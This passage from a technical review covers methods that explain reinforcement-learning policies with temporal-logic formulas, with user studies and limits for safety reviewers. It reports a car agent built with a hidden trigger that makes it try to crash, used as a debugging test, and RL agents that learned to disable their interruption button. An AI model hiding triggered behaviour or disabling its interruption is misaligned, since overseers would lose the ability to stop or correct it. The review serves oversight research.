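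A "yes" is also less certain than it appears. Boggess and colleagues argue that it proves the plan feasible because every transition in the model comes from a real run, but a path in the model can join parts of different runs. Suppose some runs complete tasks A, B, C and D in that order, while others complete B, A and C and then stop. After C, both are in the same simplified state, so the model also has a path for B, A, C, D, which no run follows. One complete run that fits the plan would prove it feasible. A "no" can be wrong if too few runs are sampled. If the agents finish the plan on 1% of runs from the most promising state, ten extra runs from there miss it about 90% of the time.

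The method is fast enough for interactive use on small problems. In 12 test cases with two to nine agents, feasible queries took 0.8 to 24 seconds and infeasible ones 2 to 127 seconds. In a user study, 88 participants read why one plan had failed and then judged whether another would work. On average, they answered 3.1 of 4 questions correctly with the new explanations and 0.6 with explanations from an adapted single-agent method. The single-agent method reports only the first failure in a plan, and half of the plans had several, so the result mainly shows that people need to be told about every failure. Participants also found the new explanations clearer and more satisfying, but did not rate them significantly better for judging whether the robots were reliable or trustworthy.

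That last result is unsurprising, since P>0 holds for a plan that succeeds once in a million runs as well as for one that succeeds on every run. A learned PLTL formula with a higher threshold distinguishes the two, but it can't show the user which part of a desired plan fails or what change would repair it.

Users may also want to see the alternative behaviour carried out. *Generating Explainable Counterfactual Policies through Temporal Logic Queries* (Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières, 2026) lets them state in LTLf how they would have liked the agent to behave, then uses reinforcement learning to produce a policy that takes this preference into account.

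### Asking to see a behaviour

ASQ-IT answers queries with video clips of the agent. The user describes the first frame, the last frame and, optionally, a condition on what happens between them. In a simulated highway, for example, the user can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and stays behind some car throughout. The user builds each query from drop-down menus, which allow about 30,000 queries for the highway.

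The program turns the user's menu choices into the LTLf formula s ∧ c ∧ X(c U e), where s describes the start, e the end and c the condition that should stay true. It converts the formula into an automaton and searches a library of recorded runs in two passes. It reads forwards until it reaches the end of a matching clip, then backwards to find where that clip begins. Searching took 0.2 seconds on average and building the automaton 1.2 seconds. The method needs recordings and a program that computes the propositions, but not transition probabilities or access to the policy's internals.

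Amitai and colleagues first tested whether people without training in logic could use the queries. They recruited 40 people online and analysed the answers of 38, who matched queries to clips or to written descriptions in six multiple-choice questions. About 90% answered correctly on four of the questions, and the success rate on the other two was above the 25% expected from guessing. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. That condition is the part of the query that relies most on temporal logic, so the menus only partly remove the difficulty of using it.

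The second study was a debugging task for 13 graduate students. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash. Eight students used ASQ-IT to look for this trigger. The other five watched clips from HIGHLIGHTS, a program that selects important moments without user input.

| | ASQ-IT (8 students) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 students) |
|---|---|---|
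| Score for first hypotheses, out of 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Score for final answer, out of 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Students whose final answer was exactly right | 4 | 1 |

The ASQ-IT group improved because its members could test their guesses. One student asked for clips with the car above another car but outside lane 2, which helped rule out a simpler explanation. Students in the other group often gave up a correct hypothesis because they couldn't find clips to confirm it. The groups are too small for the difference in final scores to be strong evidence, especially as they started from such different levels, but the students' reports of how they worked also suggest that ASQ-IT helped.

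Unlike a PLTL formula, a clip shows the events before and after a failure, including details for which nobody defined a proposition. But ASQ-IT shows at most four clips at a time, chosen at random from those that match, so a user who sees four crashes can't tell whether the agent crashes on half of its runs or on one in a thousand.

### Finding strategies in one agent's runs

A user has to suspect a behaviour before asking about it. Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, avoid this by having a program propose the formulas. It first sorts an agent's traces into clusters of similar runs, and then fills in two templates for each cluster:

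- Condition and action: at some point C holds, and from the next step the agent does A for d steps.
- Action and goal: at some point the agent starts doing A and continues until G holds.

The agent needs to do A only a chosen share of the time, such as 80%, because trained agents seldom repeat an action without interruption.

To find behaviour that is typical of the agent and not of the environment, the program compares the share p of the cluster's traces that satisfy a formula with the share q of a random agent's traces that do. If p is at least q, the score is

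p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the two rates are apart.

This score has a weakness when the random agent never satisfies the formula. Since q = 0 would make the score infinite, the program replaces zero with a tiny number, which the published scores imply is 10⁻¹⁰. A formula with p = 0.5 and q = 0 then scores 10.8, while one with p = 1 and q = 0.01 scores only 4.6. But 900 random runs without a success show only that q is probably below about 0.3%. With q = 0.3%, the first formula would score about 2.2, less than the second. The second would also rank higher by PriTL's gap.

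Sequeira and colleagues tested the framework on battles in the video game StarCraft II, where the agent has to destroy an enemy command centre. They recorded 1,000 runs each of a hand-written expert, a trained agent and a random agent, and described each run with 51 features. The expert makes a good test because it follows six known rules. One rule is to attack the command centre with aircraft whenever the expert has any. In one cluster of 207 runs, the program found that the aircraft attacked the command centre for 60 steps on every run, which the random agent practically never did. In another cluster, it recovered the expert's tendency to leave its ground units idle when the odds were poor.

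The trained agent destroyed the command centre in 13% of its runs, compared with 52% for the expert. Its formulas were also less consistent, and one of its four clusters contained just two runs. Sequeira and colleagues judged all the formulas by comparing them with the rules and replays, and did not test them on users.

This approach can show that a single policy has several strategies and uses them in different situations, whereas a PLTL formula gives one probability threshold for all of the policy's runs together. But the reported rates apply only within a cluster. The aircraft attack happened in 100% of the runs in its cluster, but that cluster contained only 23% of the expert's runs, and the clustering had grouped runs by what the agent did.

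### Searching for the goal behind a policy

Runs alone may not reveal what an agent is trying to do. Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023), in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, assume access to the policy itself and look for a formula that would have produced it. Every candidate has the form F(goal) ∧ G(constraint), where each part is a short and/or combination of given propositions. The search works as follows:

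1. The program trains a new policy to satisfy the candidate formula, with rewards based on how well it does so.
2. It compares the probabilities that the new policy and the original give to each action in a sample of states.
3. It does the same for slightly altered formulas, moves to one that matches better, and stops when none does.

The search can stop at a formula that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so the program repeats the search from several starting points. In a capture-the-flag game and a car-parking task, the program recovered the target formula from more than one starting point.

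Comparing action probabilities uses information that recorded runs barely contain. If the policy is indifferent between two actions in some state, a formula that makes one of them much better is a poor explanation. The comparison also guards against formulas so broad that almost any behaviour satisfies them, because a policy trained on such a formula would not reproduce the original's choices. However, the method requires a full training run for every candidate formula. Two policies trained on the same formula can also choose different, equally good routes, so the right formula may look like a poor match.

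PriTL can show what separates an agent from others, but not what the agent was trained to achieve. But a search limited to the form F(goal) ∧ G(constraint) excludes requirements such as visiting b after a or returning to a infinitely often, which PriTL's language can express. The search also doesn't give the probability that the policy succeeds.

*Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran, 2025) presents the group's later method, which works without the retraining. It uses TLNet, a neural network whose structure mirrors a formula of the same form. TLNet learns to distinguish 500 runs of a policy from 500 runs of random movement. Its weights show how much each proposition matters, and repeated pruning removes the smallest ones. A weight of 0.7 in the resulting formula measures importance, not probability.

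For a robot that has to reach a goal while a chaser follows it, TLNet returned "eventually reach the goal, and always avoid the chaser" in seven of ten training runs. Across seven scenarios, the most common formula appeared in 60% to 100% of runs. TLNet classified 87% to 99% of the trajectories correctly, but so did rival methods with much worse formulas, so high accuracy at telling trajectories from random movement is weak evidence for an explanation. In one capture-the-flag scenario, for example, all the methods reached about 95%, but TLNet's formula included capturing the flag, while one rival's most common formula required only that at some point neither player was in the blue team's territory.

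TLNet also missed a safety constraint. A robot arm had to push a block to a target without touching an obstacle, but the learned formula left out the obstacle. Yuasa and colleagues think this happened because the arm touched it too rarely in the sampled data. PriTL's frozen-lake formulas likewise left out the holes when both groups of policies avoided them.

Even when TLNet includes a constraint, its "always" is weaker than the G of LTL. To make training possible, TLNet replaces the lowest margin over the run with a weighted average that favours low values. Suppose the margin is 0.5 on 399 steps of a run and −1, the worst possible value, on one step. With the published settings, the average is about 0.43, which is positive, so the run counts as satisfying a constraint that it broke. A PriTL formula such as P>0.76[G ¬h] counts any run with even one fall as a failure. TLNet also ranks propositions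 by importance, which a PLTL formula doesn't do.

### Contrasting two sets of plans

*Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations*, published in 2019 by Kim, Muise and colleagues, is the work closest to PriTL in purpose. Its program, BayesLTL, takes two sets of plan traces and searches for LTL formulas that hold in one set and fail in the other. It builds candidate formulas from common templates, gives each a starting probability, and updates that probability according to how well the formula separates the sets. A few traces that break the pattern lower a formula's probability without eliminating it. In tests on standard planning problems, the program found accurate formulas even in noisy data.

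BayesLTL can show how strongly the data favour one explanation over another, whereas PriTL returns a smallest formula and doesn't measure how close other formulas came to being chosen. But each BayesLTL formula describes single traces. Even though BayesLTL tolerates noise, its formulas don't state how often a policy produces such traces, as PLTL formulas do.

### State machines and policy graphs

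Other programs extract a diagram instead of a formula from a policy. Some convert a neural network into a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Others group similar situations into an abstract policy graph, whose arrows show how the agent moves from one group to the next. A diagram can show a whole route with its branches and loops, which a short formula cannot. However, Sequeira and colleagues point out that extracted state machines are hard to interpret when nobody knows what their states mean. If each state of a policy graph has known propositions and each arrow has a probability, the graph is a Markov chain, and PriTL could learn formulas from several such graphs. Those formulas would be true of the original policies only as far as the grouping had preserved the policies' behaviour.

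## What a safety reviewer can conclude from a learned formula

A contrastive formula is most useful to someone who already knows that some policies are bad and wants to find out what they do wrong. Debugging with PriTL could go as follows:

1. The reviewer chooses propositions for every event that would matter in an accident report, including events that the task never mentions.
2. The reviewer labels policies good or bad and sets some of each aside. The good ones may come from an earlier version of the agent, or from training runs that happened to turn out well.
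3. PriTL learns a formula from the remaining policies. The reviewer also keeps the probabilities behind the threshold.
4. The reviewer reads the formula and looks for a run that satisfies it but would still be unacceptable.
5. PRISM checks the formula on the policies that the reviewer set aside.
6. The designer corrects the reward or the task and trains new policies.
7. The reviewer labels the new policies and starts again, since PriTL looks for one small difference and the policies may have several.

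Roy and colleagues did not try such a loop, but two of their frozen-lake comparisons could serve as successive rounds of one. The first produced P>0.76[G ¬h], which would lead a designer to add G ¬h to the task. In the second, the bad examples were agents given this corrected task. One of the two tied answers, P>0.49[F G a], suggests that the task also lacked a requirement to stay at the camp.

The designer should add the learned formula to the task rather than replace the task with it, because an agent whose only goal is G ¬h has no reason to go near the camp.

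The test on new policies matters because PriTL builds its formula to fit the examples it is given. If the formula correctly classifies ten new policies, each from a separate training run, the reviewer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it misclassifies fewer than 26% of such policies. To conclude that the error rate is below 5%, the reviewer needs the formula to classify 59 such policies without an error. A reviewer who changes the formula after a failed test needs another set of new policies for the next test.

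### Faults that the formula cannot show

PriTL measures differences between the good and bad policies, so it misses any fault they share. Suppose both groups fall into holes on 30% of their runs, and the bad policies also skip camp b. The gap for G ¬h (never falling into a hole) is zero, so the formula will be about camp b, and a reader could easily assume that the good policies are safe.

A reviewer can check for known dangers directly. Testing P>0.99[G ¬h] on each good policy takes one model-checking run per policy and requires no bad policies. The reviewer could also change the comparison, for example by labelling a careful hand-written controller positive and all the current policies negative. Neither approach helps find a fault that every available policy shares and nobody has thought of.

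A missing proposition can also make the formula misleading. Suppose the bad policies cross thin ice, most of which lies around camp b, and the reviewer has defined no proposition for thin ice. PriTL may then return a formula such as P>0.6[G ¬b], which is true of the good policies and false of the bad ones. A designer who relied on it as a safety rule would keep agents away from a harmless camp and leave them free to cross thin ice elsewhere.

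A new policy can satisfy the formula and still be bad, because the formula excludes only the bad behaviour in the sample. This is why PriTL returned an unordered formula for an ordered task.

### Errors in the model

The probabilities in a formula describe runs of the model, so errors in the model carry over to them. On the three-state lake, suppose the cautious step really ends in the hole with probability 0.04 instead of the model's 0.01, and in the camp with probability 0.26 instead of 0.29. The probability of G ¬h is then 0.26 / 0.30, or about 0.867, instead of 0.967, and the cautious policy no longer satisfies P>0.883[G ¬h], the formula meant to describe it.

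Such errors can grow with the number of moves the agent makes. Suppose the model puts at most a share ε of the probability on the wrong next states at each move, and the agent makes T moves on average before the outcome is settled. The satisfaction probability is then off by at most ε × T, because a real run and a simulated run can proceed identically until the model is wrong about a move, which has at most an ε chance of happening at each move. In the example, ε is 0.03 and T is 1 / 0.3, so the bound equals the actual error of 0.1. For an agent that makes 100 moves, an ε of only 0.001 also allows an error of 0.1, which is twice PriTL's tolerance.

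This error is separate from sampling error, and more simulated runs do not reduce it. Counting how many recordings of the real agent satisfy the formula can reveal it.

### What caused the difference

A formula can separate two groups of policies without showing why they differ. If the good policies came from last year's software and the bad ones from this year's, the cause could be the reward, the learning algorithm, the training time or chance. Finding the cause requires an experiment that changes one of these and holds the rest fixed.

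Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, shows that a policy can satisfy a requirement that played no part in its behaviour. The paper also shows that when the suspected cause is a missing requirement, comparing agents trained with and without it can mislead.

His main example is a frozen lake without slipping, where the agent has this task:

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

The last clause means that whenever the agent visits the square "act", it must visit "reset" at that point or later. Two routes reach the goal in eight moves without touching a hole. One goes through "act" and then "reset", while the other avoids "act", so the clause never requires a reset. Both satisfy the task with probability 1 and earn the same reward, but only an agent on the first route has shown that it resets when it should.

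Bacchiani tells the routes apart by replacing "reset" with "false", as if resetting were impossible. The last clause then becomes G ¬act. The route that avoids act still satisfies the task, so its success didn't depend on resetting. The other route now fails because it relied on a reset to satisfy the clause.

The vacuity score of a clause is the share of a policy's successful runs that would still succeed after this replacement. It is 1 if the agent always avoids act, 0 if it always goes through act and reset, and 0.3 if 30% of its successful runs avoid act. A policy that never satisfies the formula has no score.

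The meaning of a high score depends on whether the agent had an alternative. Bacchiani therefore computes the lowest score that any sufficiently successful policy could have in the same environment. For the reset clause, this minimum is zero. He also compares each policy with other trained policies that have nearly the same satisfaction probability and task reward.

He applied these measures to agents trained with three kinds of reward: the environment's own task reward, a sparse reward paid only at the end of a run that satisfies the formula, and a shaped reward that also pays for progress towards satisfying it. The results fall into six categories, which he calls regimes:

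| Regime | Meaning | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Equally successful policies differ in vacuity, and the kind of reward affects it | Reset clause on the frozen lake | Prefer policies that exercise the clause, and test situations that trigger it |
| Invariance | The clause has the same role under every reward | Every taxi agent avoided the situation that calls for a maintenance visit | Do not credit training for it |
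| Attenuation | Vacuity varies, but not with the kind of reward | Office agents fetched coffee and mail in either order | Report the variation without blaming the reward |
| Trade-off | The task reward and the formula favour different policies | With the task reward, 47 of 50 agents disabled their interruption button; with the other two, none did | Reconcile the two goals first |
| Learnability or stability split | Only some rewards reliably produce a satisfying policy | In a grid with bombs, the shaped reward succeeded in 28 of 28 runs and the others in none | Change the training method |
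| Ablation hazard | Weakening the clause is not a valid test of its influence | Most clauses in 173 published specifications | Design a different experiment |

On the frozen lake, the sparse reward raised the vacuity of the reset clause by an average of 0.237 relative to comparable policies, and vacuity was above the comparison level in 44 of 50 training runs. The shaped reward lowered it by 0.165, and the task reward had no clear effect. Bacchiani found such an excess over comparable policies only in this environment, but the result persisted when he varied the learning algorithm and its settings. All his environments are small enough for exact calculation, and larger ones would require estimates.

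Vacuity and model errors can combine, as in another of his environments, where the agent must avoid punishable behaviour even when its supervisor is absent. With the task reward or the sparse reward, all agents satisfied the formula with probability 0.5, probably because the supervisor was present half the time, which made the requirement trivially true. A reviewer whose model always included the supervisor would have computed a probability of 1 for the same agents.

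### Weakening a clause and retraining

A reviewer might test whether the reset clause influenced training by deleting it, retraining and comparing the policies. But Bacchiani proves that the objectives with and without the clause can have the same best policy. Suppose every trace that satisfies a strong formula also satisfies a weak one, and some policy satisfies the strong formula with probability 1. That policy also satisfies the weak formula with probability 1, so it earns the highest possible sparse reward under both.

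The theorem also applies to his shaped reward. The extra rewards along a run cancel out except for the first and last terms, so the expected total is c + k × (satisfaction probability), with k positive. The policies with the highest satisfaction probability therefore still have the highest expected total.

On the frozen lake, both routes are optimal with and without the reset clause. A retrained agent may therefore take a different route only because the learner broke the tie differently, and even if it takes the same route, the clause may have mattered in other training runs.

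Some such comparisons are still useful despite the theorem. If 50 training runs with the clause differed systematically from 50 without it, the change of objective would have caused the difference, even though both routes were optimal each time. Similarly, in Bacchiani's own frozen-lake result, the sparse and shaped rewards have the same optimal policies but led to different vacuity. The theorem mainly undermines conclusions from a few runs, and it doesn't apply when no policy can satisfy the strong formula with certainty.

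Bacchiani screened 4,526 places in 173 published specifications where a reviewer could weaken part of a formula. In 3,482 of them, weakening that part had the same result as weakening another, so an experiment could not have shown which part mattered. In 1,297, the whole formula depended on the part in question. Some places had both problems, and only 631 (14%) passed.

As a check, he compared two objectives that no policy can satisfy together, one requiring a visit to act and the other forbidding it. All 50 runs with each objective learned to satisfy it, and the two groups visited clearly different squares. A suitable experiment can therefore measure the influence of training.

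Most of the PriTL comparisons between right and weaker tasks have the problematic design, because the right task implies the weaker one. A policy that reaches the camp and avoids the holes also does almost perfectly on F a, which only requires reaching the camp. Training on F a allowed the bad policies to enter holes but did not force them to, and other training runs might have produced agents that avoid holes. The comparison that gave P>0.5[G F ¬a] is sounder in this respect, because its two tasks, staying at the camp and repeatedly leaving it, contradict each other.

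### Why a smallest formula has no idle clause

People wrote Bacchiani's formulas before training, whereas PriTL learns its formulas from the trained policies. Its bias toward short formulas gives some protection against vacuity, because a smallest consistent PLTL formula with a single probability bound cannot contain a clause that is vacuous in every positive chain.

The proof resembles the one for PriTL's pruning rule. Let P>m[ψ] be the formula, and let ψ′ be ψ with the vacuous clause replaced by "false". By the definition of vacuity, almost all runs that satisfy ψ in every positive chain also satisfy ψ′, so the lowest positive probability p stays the same. As before, the highest negative probability n cannot rise, and the "false" simplifies away. This leaves a shorter formula that separates the examples at least as well, so ψ was not a smallest one.

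In the reset example, suppose all the good agents avoid act, and the bad ones visit it and often fail to reset. The formula G(¬act ∨ F reset) has size 5 and separates the groups, but G ¬act has size 2 and separates them at least as well. PriTL would therefore never return the longer formula, and the shorter one describes the good agents' behavior more accurately.

The same argument also gives a lower bound on how much each clause contributes. If the learned formula has gap g, replacing a clause with "false" must reduce the gap to δ or less, because otherwise PriTL would have accepted the shorter formula. Since n cannot rise, p must fall by at least g − δ. So for some good policy, at least that share of runs satisfies the formula only because of the clause. For P>0.76[¬h U a], where the gap was about 0.46, the share is at least 0.41. For a formula whose gap barely exceeds δ, the share can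 be close to zero.

This protection has several limits:

- One good policy is enough to keep a clause in the formula. If nine good agents avoid act and the tenth visits act and then resets, G ¬act fails and the reset clause stays, though it is vacuous for nine of the ten.
- The argument doesn't cover PriTL's combinations of formulas, in which one of the parts may do no work.
- A clause that does work can still be incidental, like the one in P>0.655[X ¬a].
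- A new policy may satisfy the formula vacuously even if none of the examples did.

The shorter formula can also leave out behavior that the reviewer cares about. G ¬act is true of the good agents, but it gives no evidence of whether they would reset after visiting act, which matters if a blocked path later forces them through that square. To find out, the reviewer must start the agents at act and check whether they reset.

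### Whether people read the formulas correctly

Formulas help a reviewer only if the reviewer understands them. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to describe LTL formulas in English and to write formulas for English sentences. The researchers described 15% of the formulas wrongly, although all of them had used or studied LTL before.

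A common error with U is to think that "x until y" can hold even if y never happens. About half of the students in one class, 9 of 11 in another group and two of the researchers made this error. A reader who makes it would think that an agent can satisfy ¬h U a by avoiding the holes forever without reaching the camp. Other people assumed that x must become false when y becomes true, or read "always" into formulas that don't contain it.

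A later study from the same research programme, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, added three groups that answered questions about LTLf as well as LTL, and a class of beginners in LTL. The first three rows of the table are from the earlier study:

| Group | People | Wrong descriptions of formulas | Wrong formulas for sentences |
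|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students, written survey | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Logic students, thinking aloud | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| Students of self-programming agents, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| Students of self-programming agents, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| Attendees of a symposium on LTLf, and possibly colleagues | 24 | 20% | 34% |
| Embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 31 | 48% | 66% |
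| The same class, after the lecture | 24 | 39% | 63% |

Every group found reading formulas easier than writing them, which favours PriTL because the program writes the formulas. The questions varied between groups. The researchers also chose many of them because people had made mistakes on them before, so error rates on ordinary formulas may be lower.

A reviewer has to work out what a formula allows as well as paraphrase it. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can do this with rules written in signal temporal logic. Its 62 participants saw a map of a capture-the-flag game and a set of rules, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. They chose the right answer out of three 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing.

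People tended to approve specifications whether or not they were valid. When a specification allowed a losing plan, participants were wrong more often than right, perhaps because they stopped looking once they found a winning one. This is a serious bias for a safety reviewer, whose job is to find the bad behaviour that a specification permits. The 13 participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

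Practice with examples did not solve the problem. In a follow-up experiment with 55 participants, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, asked some of them to draw example paths that obeyed the rules before answering. Accuracy was 62% in a control group that drew nothing, 66% in a group that drew paths, and 67% in a group that was also told whether its paths were correct. These differences were not statistically significant. Guessing between the two possible answers would have given 50%.

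These specifications had between 17 and 97 symbols, far more than PriTL's, so people would probably do better with G ¬h. But none of the four studies included probability bounds, which give readers more ways to misunderstand a formula. Researchers who claim that such formulas are interpretable seldom give evidence. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim for temporal logic, and none had tested it on people other than the authors.

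### Translation into plain language

Roy and colleagues write that their explanations can be turned into natural language, which would mean nobody has to read the formulas. But the tool they cite, *NL2LTL* (Fuggitti and Chakraborti, 2023), does the opposite and converts natural-language instructions into LTL formulas. It could help a designer write a task, but it does not explain a formula that PriTL has learned.

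A translator from formulas to English would be easy to build for formulas this short, since a fixed phrase for each operator would cover most of them. It is less clear whether this would help readers. Siu and colleagues presented their specifications as formulas, English text and decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Hurley and colleagues left out translations, citing earlier findings that people apply everyday habits of interpretation to logical statements in ordinary language.

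This can happen with the word "until". *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two readings of "x until y", one in which x may continue after y becomes true and one in which x must stop. LTL uses the first, but "I'll wait until you arrive" suggests the second.

A useful translation must therefore state what the formula requires and what it permits. For P>0.76[¬h U a], it could read, "The agent reaches camp a without entering a hole first, though it may enter one afterwards. In the model, each good policy does this on more than 99% of runs, and the best bad policy does it on about 53%." Giving both probabilities also keeps the reader from mistaking the 76% threshold for the good policies' success rate.

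Siu and colleagues suggest showing example runs next to a specification, and Hurley and colleagues suggest having a program pick out edge cases, in which the agent obeys the specification but defeats its purpose. For this formula, in one such run the agent would reach the camp and then fall into a hole. A reviewer can judge that run without knowing any logic, and Roy and Huang's active learner also relies on this ability to judge runs.
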